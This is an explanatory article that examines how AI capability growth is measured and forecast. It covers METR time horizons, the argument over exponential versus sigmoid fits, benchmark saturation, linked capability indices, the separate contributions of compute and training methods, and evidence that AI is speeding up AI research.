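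The post also checks whether the points scatter randomly on both sides of each curve, as they should if the curve has the right shape. On the GPQA chart, the curve was too high for all of the latest eight models. On the HLE chart, it was too high for the earliest and latest models and too low for those in the middle, which suggests that scores were rising more steadily than an exponential curve would. But the HLE chart has only nine points, and the post assesses the alternatives by eye instead of fitting them.

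These are good reasons not to draw exponential curves through GPQA scores. But a score on a fixed test must level off near 100% whether the systems' underlying ability is slowing down, growing steadily or speeding up, so the post is wrong to call the charts evidence against ongoing exponential improvement in AI. Researchers need a measure with no maximum to tell these three cases apart.

### Exponential or sigmoid growth in time horizons

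METR's time horizon has no upper limit, because a task can be any length. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to how long a task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes.

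They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, which makes the curve for the horizon itself exponential. This fit had an R² of at least 0.96, while a straight line through the untransformed horizons fitted poorly. They chose not to fit a logistic curve because growth had not slowed, which made it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new measurements, gives the same reason.

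In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve with a floor of zero to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is on 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they wrote in February 2026. They describe the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and say that the data alone can't rule out either. *Position*, the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, which states that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

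Ge and colleagues' main statistical evidence is that the sigmoid has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. This comparison is unfair to the exponential curve, as they partly acknowledge, because the two fits minimise different errors. METR's fit minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting 1 minute when the truth is 2 counts as much as predicting 100 minutes when the truth is 200. The sigmoid fit minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, so the second error counts 10,000 times as much as the first.

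The sigmoid fit depends almost entirely on the most recent models. If the errors are in minutes, its typical error is about 5 minutes, which is small for a model with a two-hour horizon but longer than GPT-4's entire horizon of about 4 minutes. Ge and colleagues then compared the curves by the quantity that only the sigmoid had been fitted to minimise. They also judged the fit on the same points they used for fitting, which favours the sigmoid because it has three parameters and the exponential has two.

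Another result from Ge and colleagues shows how misleading this comparison can be. They tested a more flexible exponential model, which multiplies a base ability by a bonus for reasoning models. If the bonus is close to zero, the model reduces to an ordinary exponential like METR's, so it should be able to fit the horizons at least as well. But its mean squared error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, because they had fitted it to success on individual tasks instead of to the horizons.

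Later measurements offer a better test. A sigmoid with a floor of zero reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which here is June 2025. The best measured horizons at that time were between o3's 110 minutes and the 137 minutes that METR gives for GPT-5, released that August, so the ceiling must be roughly four hours. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its measurements in February 2026, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, three times that ceiling.

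The exact figure is uncertain. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks by then, and few of its tasks are long enough to test the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the estimates are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and reports that fixing one mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. An error of that size would not bring 12 hours down to four, so the sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025 was still wrong.

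METR's original exponential curve was also too low. Doubling o3's 110 minutes every 207 days gives about five hours by February 2026. So the failure of one sigmoid does not show that growth is exponential at a constant rate. A sigmoid with a later inflection and a higher ceiling could still fit all the data.

Ge and colleagues suggest that gains from larger models had begun to level off when reasoning training arrived, and that the two sets of gains together only looked like one exponential. This argument for an eventual plateau doesn't depend on the June 2025 date either. In their two-part model, base ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability in June 2026. The model's projections stay close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then level off. The leveling off would be hard to check because METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added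 in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A more careful comparison suggests that the data aren't enough to determine the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. It tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; two shapes that allow faster growth; and an S-shaped curve. By the paper's estimate, all four predict data points left out of the fit about equally well.

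The curves give very different forecasts. Under exponential growth, the horizon reaches one month of human work in about September 2028. The quadratic curve reaches it in November 2027, while the S-shaped curve almost never does. The horizon reaches 125 years in July 2032 on the exponential curve and in December 2029 on the quadratic. A METR researcher replied that the older data, back to 2019, would probably favour exponential or slightly faster growth. The author then refitted the curves to all the data and again found little difference in fit.

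The estimated growth rate also depends on which period is fitted, even for an exponential curve. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 3x a year before 2024 and about 10x a year in METR's updated data from early 2026. A line fitted to the whole series averages the two rates. A line fitted only to recent models follows the faster pace, but it relies on fewer points and may reflect a temporary burst rather than a lasting change.

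Finally, the shape of the trend depends on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons with a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI systems. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

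Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each model's ability from its pattern of successes and failures, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results were almost identical to METR's original trend. This agreement depends on difficulty rising almost steadily over most of the current tasks. They see no reason to assume that this would hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, so beyond that point a constant doubling time could mean that growth in ability is speeding up or slowing down.

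## How are rates measured when benchmarks saturate and are replaced?

A benchmark stops giving a useful yearly rate once the best systems score close to its ceiling. MMLU is too easy for the latest systems and GPQA Diamond was too hard for the earliest, so neither alone can measure progress from 2020 to 2026. To cover a longer period, researchers have to recognise when a benchmark is no longer informative and connect its scores to those on newer, harder tests.

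### Measuring saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top systems' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are that close but not near the highest achievable score, the benchmark has stagnated, and better systems may still pull ahead on it later.

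The paper's saturation index uses the best score *s*₁, the fifth-best score *s*₅ and the number of questions *n*:

SE = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*}

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

SE, the standard error, estimates how much two scores might differ by chance, and *R* compares the actual gap with it. The index *S* is 1 when the best and fifth-best scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best score is 99.2% and the fifth-best is 98.2%. The formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so *R* is 0.30 and *S* is 0.92.

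The usual standard error divides by *n* instead of √*n*. Akhtar and colleagues chose √*n* because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. The table shows how much this choice matters. The values in the last column and the GPQA Diamond row come from applying the formulas to the scores listed in the paper.

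| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between best and fifth-best | Index with √*n* | Index with *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.8 points | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| HLE | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 0.00 |

When the researchers replaced √*n* with *n* in the index, the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one is saturated.

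The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, a mixed test that regularly replaces its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though the best systems score only about 79%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) found the same pattern on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, and suggests that ambiguous questions limit the scores. Scores may also seem to stall because some leaderboards leave out newer systems. A high index can therefore be misleading. GPQA Diamond had one when its best score in the paper's data was 87.7%, but OpenAI reported 96% within about a year.

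Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks and counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was at least 0.7. By that standard, 29 were saturated, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant. The real difference may be larger, because the researchers excluded benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards, and developers often stop reporting scores on old tests that have become too easy.

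Benchmarks with more questions tended to have a lower index. This is partly built into the formula, since a test with 16 times as many questions gets half the standard error even if every score is the same. Keeping test questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, too few to draw a conclusion. Multiple-choice tests saturated about as often as tests with open-ended answers.

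### Linking tests of different difficulty

If many benchmarks saturate within two years, a long series of scores has to combine several of them. Linking places their scores on one scale by using systems that took more than one test. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind do this with a single formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

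*C* is the system's latent capability score, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores go from very low to very high over a narrow range of capability.

The formula is closely related to the log-odds used earlier, because it implies that the log-odds of a score equal α(*C* − *D*). Like ordinary log-odds, it does not account for a guessing floor or an error ceiling.

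An invented example with three systems and two tests shows how linking works. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

| System | Year | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 50% | not taken | 0 |
| B | 2023 | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | 2025 | not taken | 73% | 4 |

System A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, 0. System B scores 88%, which has log-odds of about 2, so its capability is 2. On the hard test, B scores 27%, which has log-odds of about −1, so the test's difficulty is one unit above B's capability, at 3. System C scores 73% on the hard test, which has log-odds of about 1, so its capability is 4. Capability therefore rose by one unit a year, although A and C never took the same test.

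According to the formula, system C would score 98% on the easy test. The two-unit gain from B to C would therefore raise the score by 10 points on the easy test but by 46 on the hard one.

The example works only because it assumes the hard test's slope. With a slope of 2, all four scores would fit just as well, but the hard test's difficulty would be 2.5, C's capability would be 3, and progress after 2023 would be half as fast. To estimate the slope, at least two systems must take both tests. If A also took the hard test, it should score about 5% with a slope of 1 and under 1% with a slope of 2. The estimated rate of progress from 2023 to 2025 would then depend on a few percentage points near the bottom of the scale, where scores are least informative.

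The scale also needs an anchor, because scores alone don't determine its zero or the size of its units. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. Using other benchmarks as the anchor made little difference to the estimates.

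The main dataset contains 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. It includes only systems with scores on at least four benchmarks, so that the tests overlap. The calculation estimates 253 numbers: a capability for each system and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, minus the two that the anchor fixes. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values.

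The calculation doesn't use release dates or the computing power used in training, so any steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress. But the scale measures much more than knowledge. The paper's list includes only two of the five knowledge benchmarks described at the start, MMLU and GPQA Diamond, along with tests of programming, mathematics and playing games.

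### The link from MMLU to MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro was designed as a harder successor to MMLU, so the two make a natural test of linking. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint, compared the scores of six systems that took both. The analysis fits a straight line:

log-odds on MMLU-Pro = *a* + *b* × log-odds on MMLU

If the linking formula is right, *b* is the slope of MMLU-Pro divided by the slope of MMLU. A value of 1 means MMLU-Pro is harder by a constant amount, so analysts could join the two series by shifting one of them. Costa estimated *b* at 0.976. Fitting the line to the raw scores instead gave 1.312, so each extra point on MMLU went with about 1.3 extra points on MMLU-Pro. An analyst who joined the two series in percentage points would see progress speed up by nearly a third when the test changed, even if the systems were improving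 at the same pace.

This is a good argument for linking in log-odds, but six systems are too few to show that the slopes are equal. The 95% interval for *b* runs from 0.793 to 1.159. Costa also reports that a comparison of this size has about a 6% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a difference as small as the one observed, barely above the 5% chance that a standard significance test reports a difference where there is none. With six systems, the analysis could reliably detect only differences of around 25% or more between the slopes. Detecting a 10% difference would take about 23 systems, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores.

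The tests also differ in more than difficulty, since random guessing scores lower on MMLU-Pro and its questions require more reasoning. Costa therefore treats the comparison as a stress test, not as evidence that both benchmarks measure the same thing.

A second comparison in the preprint shows that a new version of a test can change the measured rate of progress. METR replaced its first set of time-horizon tasks with a larger one, and seven systems have results on both. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones (slope on a logarithmic scale 1.206, 95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). METR's growth rates before and after the switch are therefore directly comparable only if the older systems are also measured on the new tasks.

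### Yearly rates on the linked scale

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of record-setting systems rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 is about the difference between GPT-4.5 (2.09 on their scale) and GPT-5 (2.65).

Multiplying 0.55 by a benchmark's slope gives the yearly change in log-odds on that benchmark. The paper's estimates are 1.60 for GPT-4, 2.28 for o1 and 2.51 for o3. Together with the scores given earlier, they imply a slope of roughly 0.8 for MMLU and 2.7 for GPQA Diamond. A gain of 0.55 units would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 1.6 on MMLU and 4.3 on GPQA Diamond.

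The linking formula therefore treats the faster gains on GPQA Diamond as a property of the test. This may be partly right, because MMLU scores were close to the error ceiling. But systems may also have improved faster at graduate-level science than at MMLU's broader mix of subjects. A scale with one capability number per system can't represent that difference.

The estimated rate depends fairly little on which benchmarks are included. When the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times with random benchmarks left out, the median was 0.54 units a year. The starting date matters more. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46, which barely overlaps the original interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The original interval describes only the period since 2023, so it is too narrow as an estimate of progress in general.

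The capability scores also predict results outside the original data. They account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone and a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks with enough data. This is encouraging, but both measures rise over time, so they would probably correlate fairly strongly even if they measured somewhat different abilities.

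Epoch AI turned the method into a regularly updated public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that the current version uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams, and estimates uncertainty with Bayesian statistics. The scale has different anchors from the paper's, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

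These numbers are arbitrary, so a 15% higher score does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In theory, though, a gain of 10 points means the same anywhere on the scale, so yearly rates can be compared. The two anchor systems are 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points, and the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 points a year.

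Epoch AI published newer rates based on data from 1 September 2026. It fitted separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, using only models that set a record for their type at release.

| | Non-reasoning systems | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2023 to February 2025 | September 2024 to June 2026 |
| Number of record-setters | 10 | 13 |
| First system | GPT-4 (126.2) | o1-mini (136.6) |
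| Last system | GPT-4.5 (137.6) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) |
| Points per year | 6 | 14 |

Reasoning models also started at a higher level. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

Individual scores are much less certain than the trend suggests. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro's record by 0.8 points, but the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8. If the trend continues, a new record-setter in early October 2026 should score around 166, with a 90% prediction interval from 163 to 172, a range as wide as eight months of progress.

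### What can distort the linked scale

The method uses only a system's average score on each benchmark, so researchers can include many benchmarks for which no one has published the answers to individual questions. The disadvantage is that a test's weight depends on how its makers divide it up. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions stay the same. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted as separate benchmarks, they would dominate the results. Instead, the average over MMLU's nearly 16,000 questions counts as one score, as does the average over GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

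New benchmarks cause a different problem, because their difficulty is hard to estimate while all systems score near zero. Suppose the best system scores 2% on a new test. With a slope of 1, the test's difficulty would be 3.9 units above the system's capability, and at 0.55 units a year systems would take about seven years to reach 50%. With a slope of 3, the gap would be only 1.3 units, and systems would reach 50% in a little over two years. Low scores alone give almost no information about which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high for this reason.

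The same uncertainty affects the newest systems, since saturated benchmarks can't separate them and the hardest benchmarks may not have reliable difficulty estimates yet. In the 2026 data from Epoch AI, the 90% interval is 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 but 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. Part of the difference comes from fixing GPT-5 at 150, which makes the scores of systems close to it look more certain. Still, the most recent part of the trend is the most likely to change as later scores are added.

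It is also unclear how well the index will cope once today's benchmarks are all saturated. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argued that Epoch AI should have included systems from before 2023 to show that the method can extend across generations of tests. The original paper did try this, but with only about 100 extra scores. It found that the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was well over one and a half times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which contradicts many people's impression that GPT-5 was the smaller step. The researchers suggest that people may have noticed the later gain less because many other systems came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they warn that the estimates for early systems are especially unreliable.

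Which gains count as equal on the scale depends on the formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which scores rise in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stop. It predicted scores left out of the fit about as well as the S-shaped version did. We therefore can't tell from the data how large a gain near the top of a benchmark is compared with one in the middle. Other analysts replaced the single scale altogether in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*.

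### Did progress speed up in 2024?

A linked scale could reveal a change in the pace of progress that a saturating benchmark would hide. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the record-setting systems and estimated from the data when the slope changed, which gave April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. When they included data from before 2023, the break came in mid-2024 and the later rate was about 1.7 times the earlier one.

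The researchers had set a threshold of 2 for reporting an acceleration, so the break fell just short. They also tested the detector on artificial data in which progress never sped up, and it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series.

With a false-positive rate this high, a positive result from the detector is weak evidence of acceleration. For someone who initially considers steady progress and a doubling of its speed equally likely, a positive result would raise the probability of a doubling to only 72%, even if the detector never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector together with other evidence to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

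Later data are further evidence that progress sped up. Epoch AI cites an April 2026 report that found a break in the ECI and some other measures around the arrival of reasoning models. The rate of 14 points a year has also held for almost two years, so a short burst of unusually good releases is a less likely explanation.

It is less clear whether reasoning models caused the change. The average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning systems combines two different periods. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by only 0.3 points. Over the next 12 months, up to GPT-4.5, it rose by 11.1 points, not far below the rate for reasoning models. Much of the acceleration therefore seems to have begun before o1-mini and o1-preview came out in September 2024, as the estimated break in April also suggests.

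This comparison depends heavily on GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. If the true score was near the bottom of that range, non-reasoning systems improved by about 6 points in the first year too, rather than staying flat.

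## When does progress compound, and what does that do to a forecast?

The faster pace since 2024 could continue, fade or increase again. Forecasters who expect it to increase often say that AI progress compounds, but people use that phrase for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the inputs to AI progress multiply each other. Developers train their best models with several times more computing power each year, and better methods get more out of each unit of it. Checking this requires estimates of training compute over many years and a way to compare how much compute old and new methods need for the same result.

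Another claim is that the odds of a right answer multiply by a constant factor each year. A long series of scores is enough to test this, because if the claim is true, the log-odds, or a latent capability score, should rise in a straight line.

The strongest claim is that AI progress speeds itself up, because AI systems do some of the research that goes into their successors. This claim would need evidence that the trend line keeps getting steeper, and good reason to think that the cause is AI and not, for example, larger budgets.

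### How multiplying inputs give steady gains

Ho and colleagues relate their capability score *C*, which they estimate from results on many benchmarks, to training compute:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

*F* is the number of calculations used to train the model, *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the training methods. Because of the logarithm, multiplying *F* by the same factor always adds the same amount to capability, *C*. If *k* is 0.168 and compute grows fivefold a year, capability rises by 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27, each year. In the fourth year, compute grows from 125 to 625 times its starting level, but capability still rises by about 0.27, as it did in the first year.

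To estimate *k*, the researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation has four models of different sizes trained with the same methods, so differences in capability within a generation should come mainly from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. They then subtracted *k* × ln(*F*) from the capability of each record-setting model to get *b*, which rose by 0.297 a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

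The fivefold annual growth in compute is the rate since 2020 given by Globaia, a website that compiles charts of AI progress. Its rate since 2010 is about fourfold a year. The same page mentions a doubling time of nine months, which would be only 2.5-fold a year. Adding 0.27 for compute to 0.30 for methods gives about 0.57 units a year, close to the observed 0.55.

This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because *b* is what remains after subtracting compute's contribution. The two parts must add up to roughly the observed total for any *k*, as long as the compute growth figure is about right. The table shows this for each Llama generation. The compute column assumes fivefold growth, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

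| Models used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain from compute | Total | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The yearly saving in compute could therefore be anything from nothing to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result because they can't explain why *k* is so much lower there, but they had no strong reason to leave it out. The split doesn't affect a forecast that simply extends the trend, but it matters a great deal if one input changes. If compute stopped growing, for example, progress would slow by about a third using the *k* from Llama 3.1 and by more than half using the *k* from Llama 2.

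Some analysts think methods improve much faster than sixfold a year. They take a level of capability and look for later models that reach it with less compute. When Ho and colleagues tried this, they got savings of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold, and judged the approach unreliable. A later online analysis using a different capability index found savings of 16-fold to 60-fold and argued that this direct approach deserved more weight. A critic replied that its results for different capability levels ranged from almost no saving to nearly 20,000-fold, which a dependable method would be unlikely to produce.

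The disagreement is partly about what to measure. A developer who is catching up can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, but the developer with the best model has no stronger one to learn from. Catch-up rates therefore probably overstate how much improved methods raise the frontier score. With *k* at 0.168, a 20-fold yearly saving at the frontier would add 0.50 units a year from methods alone. Adding the contribution from compute brings the total to 0.77 units a year, well above the observed rate.

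### From capability to time horizons

A capability score of 3 doesn't mean much to most people, so Ho and colleagues also convert their scale into METR's time horizons. They fitted this formula, which gives the horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × *C* − 4.58)

A capability gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, whatever the starting point. If capability rises linearly, the horizon therefore grows exponentially, even if AI contributes nothing to AI research. Exponential growth in time horizons is thus not evidence that AI is speeding up its own progress.

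The main text of the paper gives the doubling time as about 5 months, while a footnote gives about 4. The formula supports the footnote, as does the 129-day doubling time that Globaia reports for METR's data since 2023. Over three years, a horizon that doubles every 5 months grows about 150-fold, while one that doubles about every 4 months (7.6-fold a year) grows about 440-fold.

### How errors grow over several years

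The table projects capability forward at 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the two ends of the 95% interval for the yearly gain. The last column is for an invented knowledge benchmark on which the best system now scores 10% and each unit of capability adds one to the log-odds.

| Years ahead | Gain in capability | Growth of the time horizon | Score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 to 0.67 | 5-fold to 12-fold | 15% to 18% |
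| 3 | 1.35 to 2.01 | 150-fold to 1,700-fold | 30% to 45% |
| 5 | 2.25 to 3.35 | 4,000-fold to 230,000-fold | 51% to 76% |

The uncertainty in capability grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. For the time horizon, the high estimate is about twice the low one after a year, 11 times after three years and 58 times after five. The range for the benchmark score also widens at first, but must narrow as both ends approach 100%. The same trend can therefore give a forecast that is roughly right about a knowledge score but wrong by a factor of ten about the time horizon.

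Ho and colleagues made such a projection in October 2025. Over three years the trend adds 1.65 units, which they convert into a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. If we start from GPT-5's score and count all 168 hours in a week, the published formula reproduces both ends of that interval but gives about 8 weeks for the central rate, not 17. The 8-week figure probably reflects the trend better, and it equals about 33 working weeks of 40 hours.

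Even the wide interval is based on the assumption that the trend continues in one straight line. The paper's estimates of 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after it both lie outside the interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 50 and about 2,000, respectively. The conversion formula adds further uncertainty, because Ho and colleagues fitted it to models with horizons of at most a few hours and applied it to horizons of several weeks.

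### What could change the rate

Compute is the easiest driver to track. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, lists compute trends among the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value. Recent supply figures suggest continued growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. This figure covers only one supplier over one quarter, and chips are used to serve customers as well as to train models. In a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI examined the likely bottlenecks to scaling until 2030 and judged that each could be overcome.

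The main argument for a slowdown is cost. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, training runs in three years would use 125 times as much as today. If growth fell to twofold a year, the formula would give a gain of 0.41 units a year, about a quarter less than now. The gain from new methods might also shrink, because research on them needs compute for experiments. The formula doesn't account for this.

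New training methods can change the rate of improvement in ways that compute figures don't predict. The acceleration in 2024, for example, roughly coincided with growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from how well it did. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

Rapid gains from a new method may also run out. Developers began with very little reinforcement learning, so they could increase it many times over at modest cost. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Another discovery might then raise the rate of progress again, but nobody can predict when from a trend line.

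Developers can also slow down on purpose. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it halted more of its training until it had better safeguards. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 index points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point, much less than the uncertainty in any single model's score. Even a long pause by one company might not slow the frontier score, which is the score of whichever developer is ahead. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If all the leading developers did so for a year, a forecast based on the present trend would be about a year too early.

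### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence so far that AI progress compounds comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's report of 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia gives the two rates as about 15 and 29 points a year. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

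METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. In the formula above, a doubling of the total rate would then have to come entirely from methods. With the average *k*, the yearly gain from methods would have to rise nearly threefold, from 0.30 to about 0.86 units. These figures describe the whole frontier, not Anthropic in particular, but they suggest how much research output would have to change for the rate to double.

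METR attributes around 80% of the current acceleration to AI, an estimate that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes as very uncertain. Researchers mainly use the models as assistants, and fully autonomous contributions are still rare. Staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do, since faster coding helps little when everyone is waiting for the same experiment to finish.

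There are several reasons to doubt that the doubling is real or general:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other work.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look fast by comparison.
- Adding other companies' models lowers the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4, according to Globaia. The lower figure is more accurate if Anthropic was merely catching up after trailing in 2025. It is too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.
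- Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. The case for a lasting change depends heavily on unreleased models.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

Public data from all developers also point to faster progress, though less clearly. In the November 2026 version of Epoch AI's index, as Globaia reports it, GPT-4 scores 122, GPT-5 scores 150 and the newest record-holder, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 174. The record rose by about 12 points a year from March 2023 to August 2025, and by about 19 a year since then. The recent rate depends heavily on the latest model, which brought a large jump that may or may not continue.

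Even a real doubling caused by AI would not show that progress will keep accelerating. AI assistance could have sped up research once, as a better laboratory instrument might, with the pace then staying constant. In a feedback loop, each improvement would make the next one come sooner. The table compares these possibilities on the earlier invented benchmark, again starting from a score of 10%. The growth by half in the last row is arbitrary.

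| Assumption | Gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Score after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth slows to twofold a year | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 28% |
| The rate stays at 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 37% |
| The rate doubles once and then holds | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| The rate doubles and then grows by half each year | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.48 | 95% |

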